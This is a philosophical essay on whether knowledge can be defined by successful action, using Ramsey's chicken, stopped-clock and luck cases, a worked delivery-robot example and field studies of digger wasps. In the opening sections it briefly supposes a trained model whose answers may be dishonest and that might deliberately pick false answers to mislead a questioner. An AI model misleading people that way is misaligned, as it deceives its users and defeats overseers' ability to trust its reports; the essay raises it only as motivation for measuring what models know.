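# Luck, Reflex and Lookup Tables as Counterexamples to Defining Knowledge by Successful Action

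## Defining knowledge by successful action

Under an action-based definition of knowledge, a system such as a person, a chicken or a machine knows a fact when it has a state that guides its actions successfully in light of that fact. Such definitions descend from pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that explains thought through its practical effects, and usually start from a short passage that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1927. They are an alternative to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the twentieth-century critics of that analysis were the first to spell it out.

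Anyone who wants to check whether a trained model reports what it knows must first say what it is for the model to know something. The model's own answers can't settle the matter, because their honesty is in doubt. In the comments under his post *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), the independent researcher Alex Flint asked how he could find out what his robot vacuum believed if he did not trust its ordinary output channels. *Charting the landscape of machine understanding* contains a similar demand, that anyone who credits a machine with understanding should specify what understanding is and how to evaluate it. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) consider whether large language models have knowledge, first by the standard of justified true belief and then in other forms. Justified true belief is an awkward standard for a network because it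 is unclear which of its millions of numbers would be a belief and what would justify it, whereas the network's actions are much easier to find.

### Four versions of the idea

In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, Ramsey describes a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He wrote that one can say the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous and mean merely that it avoids them because of those experiences. The behaviour is a belief about poison, rather than about colour or hairiness, because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. The chicken misses a meal if it refuses a harmless caterpillar, but avoids harm if it refuses a poisonous one. Ramsey generalized that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" may count as a belief that p, and that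 the belief is true when the actions are useful.

The "only if" matters as much as the "if". Drinking water is useful to the chicken whether or not the caterpillars are poisonous, so its drinking is not a belief about caterpillars. Ramsey noted in a footnote that, for a belief of this kind, claiming that it is useful to hold the belief is therefore equivalent to claiming p.

The passage is narrower than its later fame suggests. Ramsey turned at once to the beliefs that people put into words, which he thought the proper subject for logic. He also defined belief, not knowledge. A definition of knowledge would have to add that the actions succeed, so that the chicken's belief is true, and then count true belief of this practical kind as knowledge. Ramsey did not take that last step. In a 1929 note called "Knowledge", he put forward an early form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is knowledge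 only if a reliable process produced it. An action-based definition lacks that requirement, so it can count coincidental success as knowledge.

In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea from the chicken to every belief and replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his principle that the truth condition of a belief is "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire would together cause. The word "any" matters because the same belief can cause different actions when combined with different desires. In Nanay's example, the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard leads someone who wants a cookie to open the cupboard, and leads a parent who wants to keep cookies from a child to lock it. Both get what they want provided that the cookies are in the cupboard, and that shared condition is what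 the belief is about.

The principle also covers actions that never happen. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) stress that it concerns the actions a belief would lead to, whatever the desire, and they use this to answer a familiar complaint about pragmatism, that some false beliefs are useful. A false belief that leads to success on one occasion would lead to failure on others, so even in Whyte's version, a single success does not make a belief true.

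Philosophers call the resulting theory success semantics, and most of the argument about it concerns true beliefs that fail to bring success. Simon Blackburn objected that no fact guarantees success, because the agent may have any number of other false beliefs. Someone who rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard won't find them if she wrongly thinks the cupboard is upstairs. The standard reply, as Nanay sets it out, treats beliefs like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. A belief combines with different beliefs in different actions, and its content is the condition that it contributes to the success of all those actions.

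Robert Brandom's objection is harder to answer. An agent's beliefs may all be true, yet her action may fail because the cupboard door is locked, a possibility she never considered. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. Nanay argues that this reply faces a dilemma. If the extra belief is just what a person needs in order to be moved to act, it is too weak to guarantee success, since people often act on a mere chance of success. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success, the principle is true by definition and explains nothing. Nanay therefore applies Ramsey's idea only to the mental states that immediately precede an action, not to beliefs in general. Dokic and Engel keep the full principle. They hold that most of the beliefs in question are implicit, and that the agent's experience of acting would justify them if she formed them. González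 de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, considers the theory's problems unsolved.

A person can know where the cookies are and still fail to get them because a door is locked. This is only a modest problem for the definition, but it means that "successful" has to mean successful as far as this fact is concerned, when nothing else is in the way. Assuming away other obstacles doesn't solve the separate problem that an action can succeed without any grasp of the fact.

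One can also define knowledge directly, without going through belief, as having information and the capacity to use it in action. A state carries information about a fact, in the usual sense, when the two vary together, as the rings of a tree vary with its age. The tree has this information but cannot use it, whereas a forester who has counted the rings can use it to decide which tree to fell. The capacity need not be in constant use, so a woman who knows where the spare key is still knows it during the weeks when she doesn't need it.

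Allowing for unused knowledge helps with a case that troubled Flint. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks and nobody acts on the map. Flint thought it strange to deny that there was knowledge on board just because no one used it. If capacity is enough, the crew had knowledge, since they could have steered by the map. Whether the map alone counts as knowledge is less clear, because nobody can steer by it until they read it. One commenter on the post suggested that people call maps knowledge because they expect someone nearby to be able to read them. That sounds right, and it means the capacity belongs to the map and its likely readers together.

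Flint's own wording is the broadest. In a sequence of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagined pointing to a region inside a closed physical system and claiming that knowledge is accumulating there, and asked how one could test the claim given only the physics. He tried several definitions based on a correspondence between the region and the rest of the world, including resemblance, as between a map and its territory, and mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information failed because it did not separate raw sensor data from a useful model built from that data. So he turned to action, and considered knowledge as "that which precipitates effective goal-directed action". On this definition, one may conclude that knowledge exists wherever an entity takes effective, goal-directed action.

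Flint's wording doesn't mention belief, desire or content, which makes it the easiest version to apply to a machine and also the easiest to satisfy. It implies that a system that acts effectively has knowledge, but doesn't specify what the system knows. Ramsey and Whyte specified this using the condition under which the action succeeds, and we have to borrow that condition before we can use Flint's wording to decide whether a system knows a particular fact. Flint had used this wording as an informal standard for judging his earlier candidate definitions, and he went on to sharpen it into a test that moves a system from one environment to another partway through a task.

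### What attracts people to it

The definition does not require the knower to have language. A chicken cannot say that caterpillars are poisonous, but we can observe that it refuses to eat them. The definition also does not require consciousness, which is disputed even in animals much closer to humans than chickens are. Nor does it depend on what the system is made of. If a state is the belief that sharks are near because of the behaviour it tends to produce, then a swimmer, a seabird and an octopus can share that belief despite their very different nervous systems, and so in principle can a computer.

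The other attraction is that an outsider can run the test. The tester fixes a task, varies the fact, and counts how often the system succeeds, without needing a theory of the system's internal code or having to trust its testimony. The test also distinguishes a system that can use a fact from one that merely contains a trace of it, which Flint's correspondence measures had failed to do.

For a language model the relevant action is usually an answer, and the same answer can count for or against knowledge depending on what the model is trying to do. If the goal is to answer truly, a false answer is a failure and counts against knowledge. If the goal is to mislead a questioner, the false answer is a success, and a model that reliably picked false answers would need to be rather good at identifying the true ones.

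It is difficult to say what a desire is for. Whyte's principle explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so it would be circular to explain what a desire is for by the actions it causes in combination with true beliefs. Some philosophers try to avoid the circle by letting natural selection settle what a desire is for. Dokic and Engel report the view that Ramsey's principle needs such an independent account of desires, but they reject it because they think no independent account is possible. The question can stay open here because, in every case that follows, the goal is part of the description of the system and is fixed before we assess how well the system does.

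### Possible worlds, policies and tracking

Philosophers use possible worlds to state precisely what a system would or could do in other circumstances. A possible world is a complete way things could be. The actual world is one of them, and another is just like it except that a particular coin landed tails. Saying that the coin could have landed tails means that there is a possible world in which it did.

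Nearby worlds matter more than distant ones. A nearby world is a way things could easily have been, differing little from how they are. A world in which a wire came loose this morning is nearby, while one without electricity is far off. There is no agreed way to measure this distance, and disputes about particular cases often depend on how near a world is. Nearness also differs from high probability, since a wire may rarely come loose even though a small knock would loosen it.

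A policy is the rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. Gears, neurons, a printed list and a planning program can all implement the same policy, provided they give the same action for the same observation.

A commenter on Flint's post described a way to connect policies with worlds, which he took from economics. An agent picks an action for every possible world in advance. Ignorance restricts her choice, because she must pick the same action for any two worlds she cannot tell apart. His example is a medieval smith whose iron varies in composition. If the smith cannot distinguish two sorts of iron, he has to treat them alike, even if one of them would do better in a hotter fire. If someone gives him a slip of paper whose symbols differ with the composition of the iron, the new information widens his choice of policies, and he can treat each sort as it needs.

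A system tracks a fact if its state or action depends on that fact, so that a different fact would have led to a different state or action. A thermometer on the wall tracks the temperature of the room. A painting of a thermometer reading 20 degrees does not, even though the two agree when the room is at 20 degrees. Looking at both at that temperature would not reveal the difference, which is that only the real thermometer's reading would fall if the room were colder.

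A robot can track the correct door perfectly and never succeed, if somebody has wired it to drive to the wrong door every time. A robot can also succeed without tracking anything. If it always drives left, it succeeds whenever the left door is correct. This second robot is the problem for a definition of knowledge based on successful action.

### The delivery-robot example

The following case is invented and small enough that readers can check every number by hand. It is the test for every condition that follows.

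A robot must leave a parcel at whichever of two doors is open. Exactly one is open on each delivery. Above the doors hangs a lamp that points left or right and usually marks the open one. There is also a sound, which always comes from the open door. The robot's sensors register both signals, its wheels work, and the open door is never blocked, so that Brandom's locked cupboards do not arise. Four worlds cover all the possibilities:

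| World | Open door | Lamp | Sound | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | 45% |
| 2 | right | right | right | 45% |
| 3 | left | right | left | 5% |
| 4 | right | left | right | 5% |

Each door is open half the time. The lamp is right in nine deliveries out of ten, whichever way it points. When it points left, for example, the robot is in World 1 or World 4, and World 1 is nine times as common. The combination of lamp and sound is different in each of the four worlds, so a robot that uses both signals can tell all four apart. A robot that uses only the lamp cannot distinguish World 1 from World 4, or World 2 from World 3, so, like the smith with his two sorts of iron, it must do the same thing in both worlds of each pair.

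There are five candidate controllers. The first always drives left. The second, the lamp-follower, drives to the door the lamp marks and does not use the sound. The third has a partial table, a list that pairs observations with actions. The table has one row for the signals of World 1 (lamp left, sound left: go left) and one for those of World 2 (lamp right, sound right: go right). For any other observation, the controller goes left. The fourth has a complete table, which gives the correct door for each of the four observations. The fifth works out from the signals where the open door is and then plans a route there, without using a table.

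To get a controller's success rate, one adds up the shares of the worlds in which it reaches the open door. In symbols, write P(w) for the share of world w, o(w) for what the sensors register there, d(w) for the open door, and π for the controller's policy. The rate is

Σ P(w) · [π(o(w)) = d(w)],

where the sum runs over the four worlds and the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. For the partial table this gives 45% for World 1, 45% for World 2, 5% for World 3, where the fallback happens to be the open door, and nothing for World 4, where it is not.

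| Controller | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | delivers | fails | delivers | fails | 50% |
| Lamp-follower | delivers | delivers | fails | fails | 90% |
| Partial table | delivers | delivers | delivers | fails | 95% |
| Complete table | delivers | delivers | delivers | delivers | 100% |
| Inference and planning | delivers | delivers | delivers | delivers | 100% |

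Which of the five know which door is open?

In a single delivery in World 1, all five controllers drive left and succeed. If acting successfully on that one occasion is enough for knowledge, then all five know that the left door is open, even the always-left controller, which would have driven left if both doors had been closed. Few people would accept that conclusion. A single delivery in World 3 is no better as a test, because the always-left controller succeeds while the lamp-follower, which at least responds to something, fails.

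The obvious remedy is to define knowledge by the success rate over many deliveries. This excludes always-left, which succeeds only 50% of the time. But the definition then needs a pass mark, and it is hard to justify putting one between the lamp-follower's 90% and the partial table's 95%, when that difference comes entirely from a fallback that is right in one rare world and wrong in the other. A pass mark of 100% avoids the choice, but by that standard hardly any person or animal knows anything from an ordinary signal.

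Even then, the complete table and the planner remain. They have the same policy, producing the same action for each of the four observations, so no number of these deliveries will distinguish them. Someone who thinks that the planner knows where the open door is and that the table does not must point either to how the two controllers work internally or to what they would do in worlds other than these four.

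## Success by coincidence

The always-left controller delivers its parcel in World 1, but only by coincidence, since nothing it does depends on which door is open. Under the action-based definition, effective action is enough for knowledge, so the controller would count as knowing which door is open. But being right by coincidence isn't knowing, so the definition is too weak.

A defender can deny that a coincidental success was ever "effective" in the intended sense, or accept that a lucky hit is knowledge, which few have wanted to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, epistemologists agreed almost universally until the twenty-first century that knowledge excludes luck. They can't have meant every kind of luck, because luck is so common that nobody would then know anything. A woman who happens to look out of the window just as a fox crosses her garden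 is lucky to have seen it, but she still knows that it was there. The kind that excludes knowledge is veritic luck, which is luck in being right, given the way one formed the belief.

### Larissa, the stopped clock and the avalanche

In Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a), Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never travelled it and does not know it, but has a correct opinion about which road it is. The second man will guide people there just as well as the first. Meno wonders why anyone then values knowledge above true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are useful while people hold them, but people tend to lose them until they work out why they are true. The opinions then become knowledge.

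Socrates grants that a successful journey doesn't show whether the guide knew the way. That might become clear later, for instance if a stranger insisted on the other road and the guide had no reason to disbelieve him.

The man with the true opinion need not have been lucky, since he may have asked someone who knew. His success would be a coincidence if his informant had meant to send him the wrong way but was himself mistaken about the roads. The deception and the mistake would then cancel out, and the party would reach Larissa. González de Prado Salas gives a modern equivalent, in which a passenger wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, and catches it because his watch is an hour fast.

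In Bertrand Russell's 1948 example, a man looks at a stopped clock at the moment when its hands are right. His only error is assuming that the clock is running, and he forms a true belief about the time without knowing the time. A stopped twelve-hour clock is right for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so a glance at a random moment has one chance in 720 of being right.

*Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) turns Russell's case into one about action. Silvia, a British spy, must send a radio signal at exactly 4 p.m. on Tuesday. The clock on her equipment is normally very reliable, but it stopped at 4 p.m. on Monday. She happens to look at it exactly 24 hours later and sends the signal on time. Her true belief about the time guides her action, and the action achieves her goal, so the episode, taken on its own, fully meets the definition.

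The last of the traditional cases comes from discussions of knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is true. A person caught in an avalanche mistakes the snow for water, makes swimming motions and escapes. The case only requires that the motions worked, so it doesn't matter that the benefit of swimming in a real avalanche is uncertain. In *Avalanche Survival Strategies for Different Parts of a Flowing Avalanche*, Birkeland, Meiners and Bartelt (2008) found no direct scientific evidence for or against it.

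This escape is a counterexample to only some versions of the definition. Flint's broad wording requires only effective, goal-directed action, so it implies that the escape from the avalanche involved knowledge. A version that requires a true belief, as one built on Ramsey or Whyte would, excludes the belief that the snow is water but not Silvia's belief, which is true. Her case is therefore the better counterexample to the definition in general.

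### How lucky was the robot?

In 2005, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard gave an account of luck in terms of possible worlds. Roughly, an event is lucky if it occurs in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more exact version of his view for beliefs, on which a belief is lucky if it is true but is false in most of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. The account also applies to action if we replace true belief with success and keep the method of choosing the action the same.

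The always-left controller's method is to drive left, and it succeeds in World 1. Suppose whoever opens the doors could easily have opened the right one instead, so that Worlds 2 and 4 are nearby. The controller would have driven left in those worlds too, and failed. Its success in World 1 was therefore lucky in Pritchard's general sense.

The more exact wording requires failure in a majority of worlds. If we weight the worlds by their share of deliveries, always-left fails in only 50% of cases, so its success would not count as luck. Yet someone who correctly guesses the toss of a fair coin is surely lucky, and she would be wrong only half the time. "A wide class" seems the better standard, although it is vaguer.

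Mark Heller uses a different standard, counting a true belief as lucky if it is false in even one of the worlds that matter in the context. By that standard the lamp-follower is lucky in World 1 too, if World 4 is one of those worlds, because the lamp also points left there but the right door is open. The central dispute about the safety condition on knowledge is how much error in nearby worlds a knower may be liable to. Wayne Riggs and E. J. Coffman explain luck by a lack of control instead of by nearby worlds. They would presumably agree that the always-left controller succeeds by luck, because it has no control over whether its choice matches the open door.

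### A lucky choice and a lucky outcome

Silvia was lucky in when she chose to act, and everything then went to plan. Luck can also enter after the choice, as it does for J. L. Austin's golfer, who holes a difficult shot. In *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, Carter and Czarnecki imagine that he does so with a shaky stroke and an unlikely bounce off a tree. The golfer may know exactly where the hole is, and his luck with the ball is no reason to doubt that knowledge.

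Pavese and colleagues take a similar example from the philosophy of action. A speaker intends to knock over his glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor. He does not knock it over intentionally, but he still knows how to knock over a glass.

A robot can also succeed by luck after a bad choice. Suppose that in World 3 the lamp-follower heads for the right-hand door, which is closed, but hits a kerb and rolls back to the open door on the left. Somebody who only counts delivered parcels will record a success. A defender of the action-based definition can fairly reply that the controller's state did not guide the robot to the open door, because the kerb sent it there.

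That reply doesn't work for always-left in World 1. Its rule took it to the open door, and Silvia's belief likewise led her to press the button at the right minute. In both cases the state produced the successful action in the ordinary way, but the state matched the fact by coincidence.

### Knowledge that fails through bad luck

Bad luck can also make an agent fail despite its knowledge. If the planning controller infers that the left door is open and then loses a wheel, it fails to deliver, but losing the wheel doesn't make its inference any worse. Brandom's locked cupboard is another example. In a similar case from González de Prado Salas, a person correctly believes that she poured water into her flask, but stays thirsty because the flask has a hole in it.

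Dokic and Engel's appeal to implicit beliefs doesn't help here. González de Prado Salas objects that the experience of acting can justify a belief that nothing stands in the way only when the action succeeds. Drinking from the flask gives the thirsty woman good grounds to think that it has no hole, but failing to drink doesn't. The failures, however, are the cases that need explaining. If she has no implicit false belief about the hole, then her true beliefs led to failure, as Brandom said they could.

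Even if agents have implicit beliefs about every obstacle, someone still has to separate those beliefs from the one under study. For example, a cook who believes that the water in a pot is boiling can act on that belief by adding pasta or by using the water to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. Rotten pasta would ruin only the meal, and enough salt would ruin only the calibration. Comparing the two actions removes both obstacles and leaves the boiling water as the shared condition of success. But very low air pressure would ruin both, and there may always be some further obstacle that every available action shares. The difficulty is worse for an animal that can use a belief in only a few ways.

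In Simon Blackburn's version, truth is necessary for non-accidental success but need not guarantee it. He holds that a mental representation is about whatever helps to explain the typical successes of actions based on it. This allows for failure when the flask leaks and excludes Silvia's signal as an accident. But González de Prado Salas doubts that one can identify the non-accidental successes without already knowing what the representation is about. He also argues that they are not simply the most frequent ones.

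The first of these doubts matters less for the delivery robot, because the example already specifies which fact is in question. But the notion of an accident still needs explaining, and a defender of the definition has to rule accidents out.

### What people say about lucky successes

The argument assumes that a coincidental success is not knowledge, and philosophers usually support this with their own judgements about cases. Pavese and colleagues instead recruited residents of the United States online and gave each of them one short story, in either a lucky version or a control version without the luck. Participants then rated, from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree), how much they agreed that the character knows the relevant fact, that she knows how to do what she did, and that she did it intentionally.

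In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague won a promotion. He wrongly thinks it was Ed, and writes to an address he wrongly thinks is Ed's. Susan won the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In another story, a desert guide leads her group towards a mirage and finds a pool that happens to be there. In the lottery story, a man who hates cruises wants to lose a draw whose prize is a cruise. He picks one number out of a million at random and loses. In the control version, he knows which number will win because he has learned that the draw is rigged, and he picks another.

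The table gives the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, with the control version first and the lucky version second.

| Story | Participants | Knows the fact | Knows how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mix-ups, including Alvin's | 478 | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Lottery | 157 | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Mirage | 159 | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
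| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

Luck lowered the ratings for knowing the fact and for acting intentionally in every study. It also lowered the ratings for knowing how, except in the stopped-clock case. Participants agreed almost as strongly that Silvia knew how to send the signal at exactly 4 p.m. when the clock had stopped as when it was working, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

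Pavese and colleagues suggest that people took the statement to be about what Silvia can usually do, so they reworded it to be about her device on that Tuesday. This time luck did reduce agreement, but the average was still 31, well on the side of saying that she knows how. The result supports their explanation but doesn't show that people deny that Silvia knows how.

The researchers also report a statistical analysis in which knowledge ratings partly account for the effect of luck on intention ratings. This fits their view that knowing how to do something is part of what makes doing it intentional. However, the same people gave all three ratings on the same page, so the analysis cannot establish that one judgement produced another.

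An earlier experiment by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, which Pavese and colleagues discuss, seems to point the other way. In its story, pranksters have replaced all but one of a library's copies of a home repair manual with faulty ones. Charlie happens to pick the good copy and learns from it how to change a lightbulb. Participants tended to agree that he knows how. Pavese and colleagues answer that participants also tended to agree that Charlie knows the method works, so the story may not contain the kind of luck that destroys knowledge. Charlie's case also differs from Silvia's. He was lucky to get good instructions, but now that he has them he can change one bulb after another, whereas her next signal will be late.

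On the whole, the results support the premise for knowledge of facts, the kind of knowledge the action-based definition is about. In four of the five studies, the average participant disagreed that the lucky character knew the fact. In the fifth, about a lottery, people mildly agreed that the man knew he would lose. The results give weaker support for the same premise about knowing how.

### Did "effective" always mean "reliably effective"?

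A defender of the definition may say that these cases count only against careless wording. Nobody calls a medicine effective just because one patient recovered after taking it. If "effective" means reliably effective, the definition does not imply that Silvia knew the time or that the always-left controller knew which door was open.

It is natural to require that success be reliable, and philosophers of know-how have added the same requirement for a similar reason. Carter and Czarnecki note that a man who can open one lock in a thousand doesn't know how to pick locks, so anyone who explains know-how as an ability has to mean a reliable one. But reliability is the proportion of successes in some set of situations, so it depends on which situations are counted.

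The always-left controller's success rate depends on which deliveries are counted. It succeeds in 50% of all deliveries. When the lamp points left, as it does in Worlds 1 and 4, it succeeds in 45 out of every 50 deliveries, or 90%, the same rate as the lamp-follower. When the sound comes from the left, it succeeds every time. A delivery in World 1 belongs to all three sets, so the defender must say which set determines whether the controller was reliable on that occasion.

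Silvia's case has the same problem. Over all the occasions when people have relied on her clock, it has nearly always led them to act on time, but since Monday afternoon it has been almost useless. Participants who took "knows how" to be about what she can usually do, and "knows that it is exactly 4pm" to be about that Tuesday, were in effect using different sets of occasions.

One way to choose is to count only normal conditions, as Katherine Hawley does in her account of knowing how, but then someone has to decide what is normal. Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, examines Hawley's suggestion that the description of what a person knows how to do could include the favourable circumstances. A baker would know how to make good bread when she has the ingredients, is concentrating, her oven keeps working, and so on. If every favourable circumstance is included,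 the claim becomes that she succeeds in the circumstances in which she succeeds. Hawley thinks this circularity is harmless because, on her view, knowing how also requires some further warrant. The action-based definition doesn't require one. If its defender may choose the circumstances in this way, always-left counts as perfectly reliable at finding the open door whenever the open door is the left one.

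Ludușan prefers to require that the person would usually succeed, and to judge this with statistical tests, which have the advantage of accounting for the number of trials. A single delivery is weak evidence, whereas always-left has only one chance in 1,024 of succeeding ten times in a row if each door is equally likely to be open each time. But these tests start from a sample, and the tester has to decide in some other way which situations to sample from.

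A better answer groups together all the situations in which the system would have used the same method. Always-left does not respond to the lamp or the sound, so there is no reason to count only the deliveries in which they point left. Counting all the deliveries brings its success rate back to 50%, while the lamp-follower's stays at 90%. This answer also explains why the choice of situations isn't simply up to the tester. But it leaves open how far to look beyond the actual deliveries, and whether the doors could have opened in some other pattern.

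High reliability does not always bring knowledge either. The man who wants to lose the lottery has a method that works 999,999 times in a million, yet participants on average slightly disagreed that he knows how to lose it. Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, argue that a misunderstanding can undermine know-how even in someone who has the ability. In their example, which Carter and Czarnecki discuss, a novice skater called Irina is badly wrong about how to do a jump, the salchow. But a neurological abnormality makes her perform the correct movements whenever she tries to perform the wrong ones, so she lands the jump every time. The avalanche victim would be like her if he mistook snow for water in every avalanche.

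Carter and Czarnecki accept that Irina doesn't know how to do the jump, but deny that her reliable success is due to an ability of hers. They argue that the cause of her success is not properly integrated with the rest of her psychology. This may be right about skaters, but to apply it to a controller, we would have to say which of the controller's parts belong to the system in the relevant way, and an outsider can't determine that just by counting deliveries.

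Reliability can also come entirely from the surroundings. If a caretaker permanently bolts the right door shut and leaves the left one open, the always-left controller will deliver every parcel. It now fails in no nearby world, so its success is no longer lucky on Pritchard's account. Its wiring hasn't changed, and it still doesn't respond to the doors.

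## Success by fixed reflex

Unlike the always-left controller, a fixed reflex responds to a stimulus, but the response is built in and the system cannot revise it during its lifetime. For example, when something brushes a person's eyelashes, her eyelid closes before she has time to think. The blink reliably protects her eye because things that touch the lashes are often about to touch the eye, and that connection is not a coincidence. Yet few people would say that the nerves that close the eyelid know that something is about to touch the eye.

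Requiring reliable success excludes the always-left controller but not reflexes. The lamp-follower is a reflex, and it succeeds in 90% of deliveries. Suppose an engineer replaces its lamp sensor with a microphone, so that the robot always drives towards the sound. The sound always comes from the open door, so this sound-follower delivers the parcel in all four worlds. It has the same policy as the planning controller, and it would meet even a pass mark of 100%.

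### The wasp and the cricket

The standard example of a reflex that looks like knowledge is the nesting routine of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the version that philosophers know to a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge. In Wooldridge's telling, the wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. Wooldridge reports that this happened forty times on one occasion.

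Daniel Dennett quoted the passage in 1973 as an example of behaviour that one can explain mechanically, without mentioning intentions. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to express a fear about free will, that people may be like the wasp, though less obviously. Hofstadter found "something supremely unconscious about the wasp's behavior" and coined the word "sphexishness" for it. He proposed that consciousness is simply the highest degree of the opposite quality.

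The story is a counterexample to the action-based definition because, until somebody interferes, the wasp seems to know whether her burrow is ready for the cricket. She inspects it, then acts, and her young get their food. But moving the cricket doesn't change the burrow, so if she had learned anything usable from inspecting it seconds before, she would pull the cricket straight in instead of inspecting again. According to the story, the cricket's position triggers each step, and the sequence works only because crickets usually stay where wasps leave them.

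### What the experiments found

The wasps' actual behaviour is less tidy. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also found a colony of the same species whose members soon began to drag the cricket straight in. He decided that these wasps were the exception. Wooldridge's apparent source, *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, went on in the same paragraph to describe an American wasp that broke out of the loop. Wooldridge left her out. These are the main results in Keijzer's review:

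| Observer | Wasp | Result when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit forty times; in another colony, some wasps changed after two or three trials and others later |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on three days, changed after four, four and seven repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to twenty repetitions before the wasp changed |
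| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | One wasp repeated the visit fifteen times, then seized the caterpillar before he could move it |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times and ten broke the loop |

Jane Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She put the prey in fifteen places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Twelve wasps always repeated the visit and ten did not. Another five gave up looking for their prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped. The twelve persistent wasps might eventually have stopped too, since Baerends saw wasps change their behaviour only after twenty repetitions and Brockmann ended her test at fifteen.

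Going back inside may also be useful. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. For these wasps, the supposed inspection is part of bringing the prey in. Parasites are another possible reason to look again. Brockmann thought the repetition almost certainly helped with prey that gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide away even when no experimenter moves them. Teschner watched one wasp lose hers this way six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

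So the real *Sphex* is a poor example of a fixed reflex. Keijzer complains that writers keep using the story even when they know about the contrary results, and he asks whether theories should instead start from what animals actually do. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the wasp as evidence about insects. But the objection to the definition still holds, because a definition of knowledge has to give the right answer for possible systems as well as actual ones, and a wasp could be built as Wooldridge described. The sound-follower would work equally well as an example.

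Keijzer also suggests that the story is persuasive partly because the cricket test shows an experimenter in complete control of the wasp. He compares this to a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, in which displays that normally gave viewers an impression of a living thing stopped doing so when the viewers could start them at will. He did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, some of the story's force comes from the experimenter's control rather than from what the wasp can keep track of, which bears on how far to trust the judgement that the wasp doesn't know.

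### Wasps that keep track of their nests

Some digger wasps return to feed their young over several days, and this takes more than a chain of triggers. In 2025 Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster published *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild*, a study of *Ammophila* wasps on a heath in Surrey. A mother may have up to nine nests at once, each with one offspring, in bare sand among hundreds of other females' nests. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries, or about 19, went to another female's nest.

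That figure measures only whether the wasps found their own nests, not whether they delivered food to those nests in the right order. Mothers generally fed their offspring in order of age without checking them again first, but they made more mistakes in the order when they had more offspring or when one had died.

Field told the press that the wasps remember what they have fed their young. When the researchers gave an offspring a larger first caterpillar, its mother waited longer before bringing more. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, however, attributes this delay to her inspecting the nest again, not to her remembering the size of the first meal. The mothers relied on memory when another inspection would have exposed the offspring to parasites, and looked again when the risk was lower.

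An inspection can reverse a wasp's response to the same stimulus. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered *Ammophila pubescens* mothers a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow. Just before the inspection, 22 of 25 wasps rejected it. Just after, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took one.

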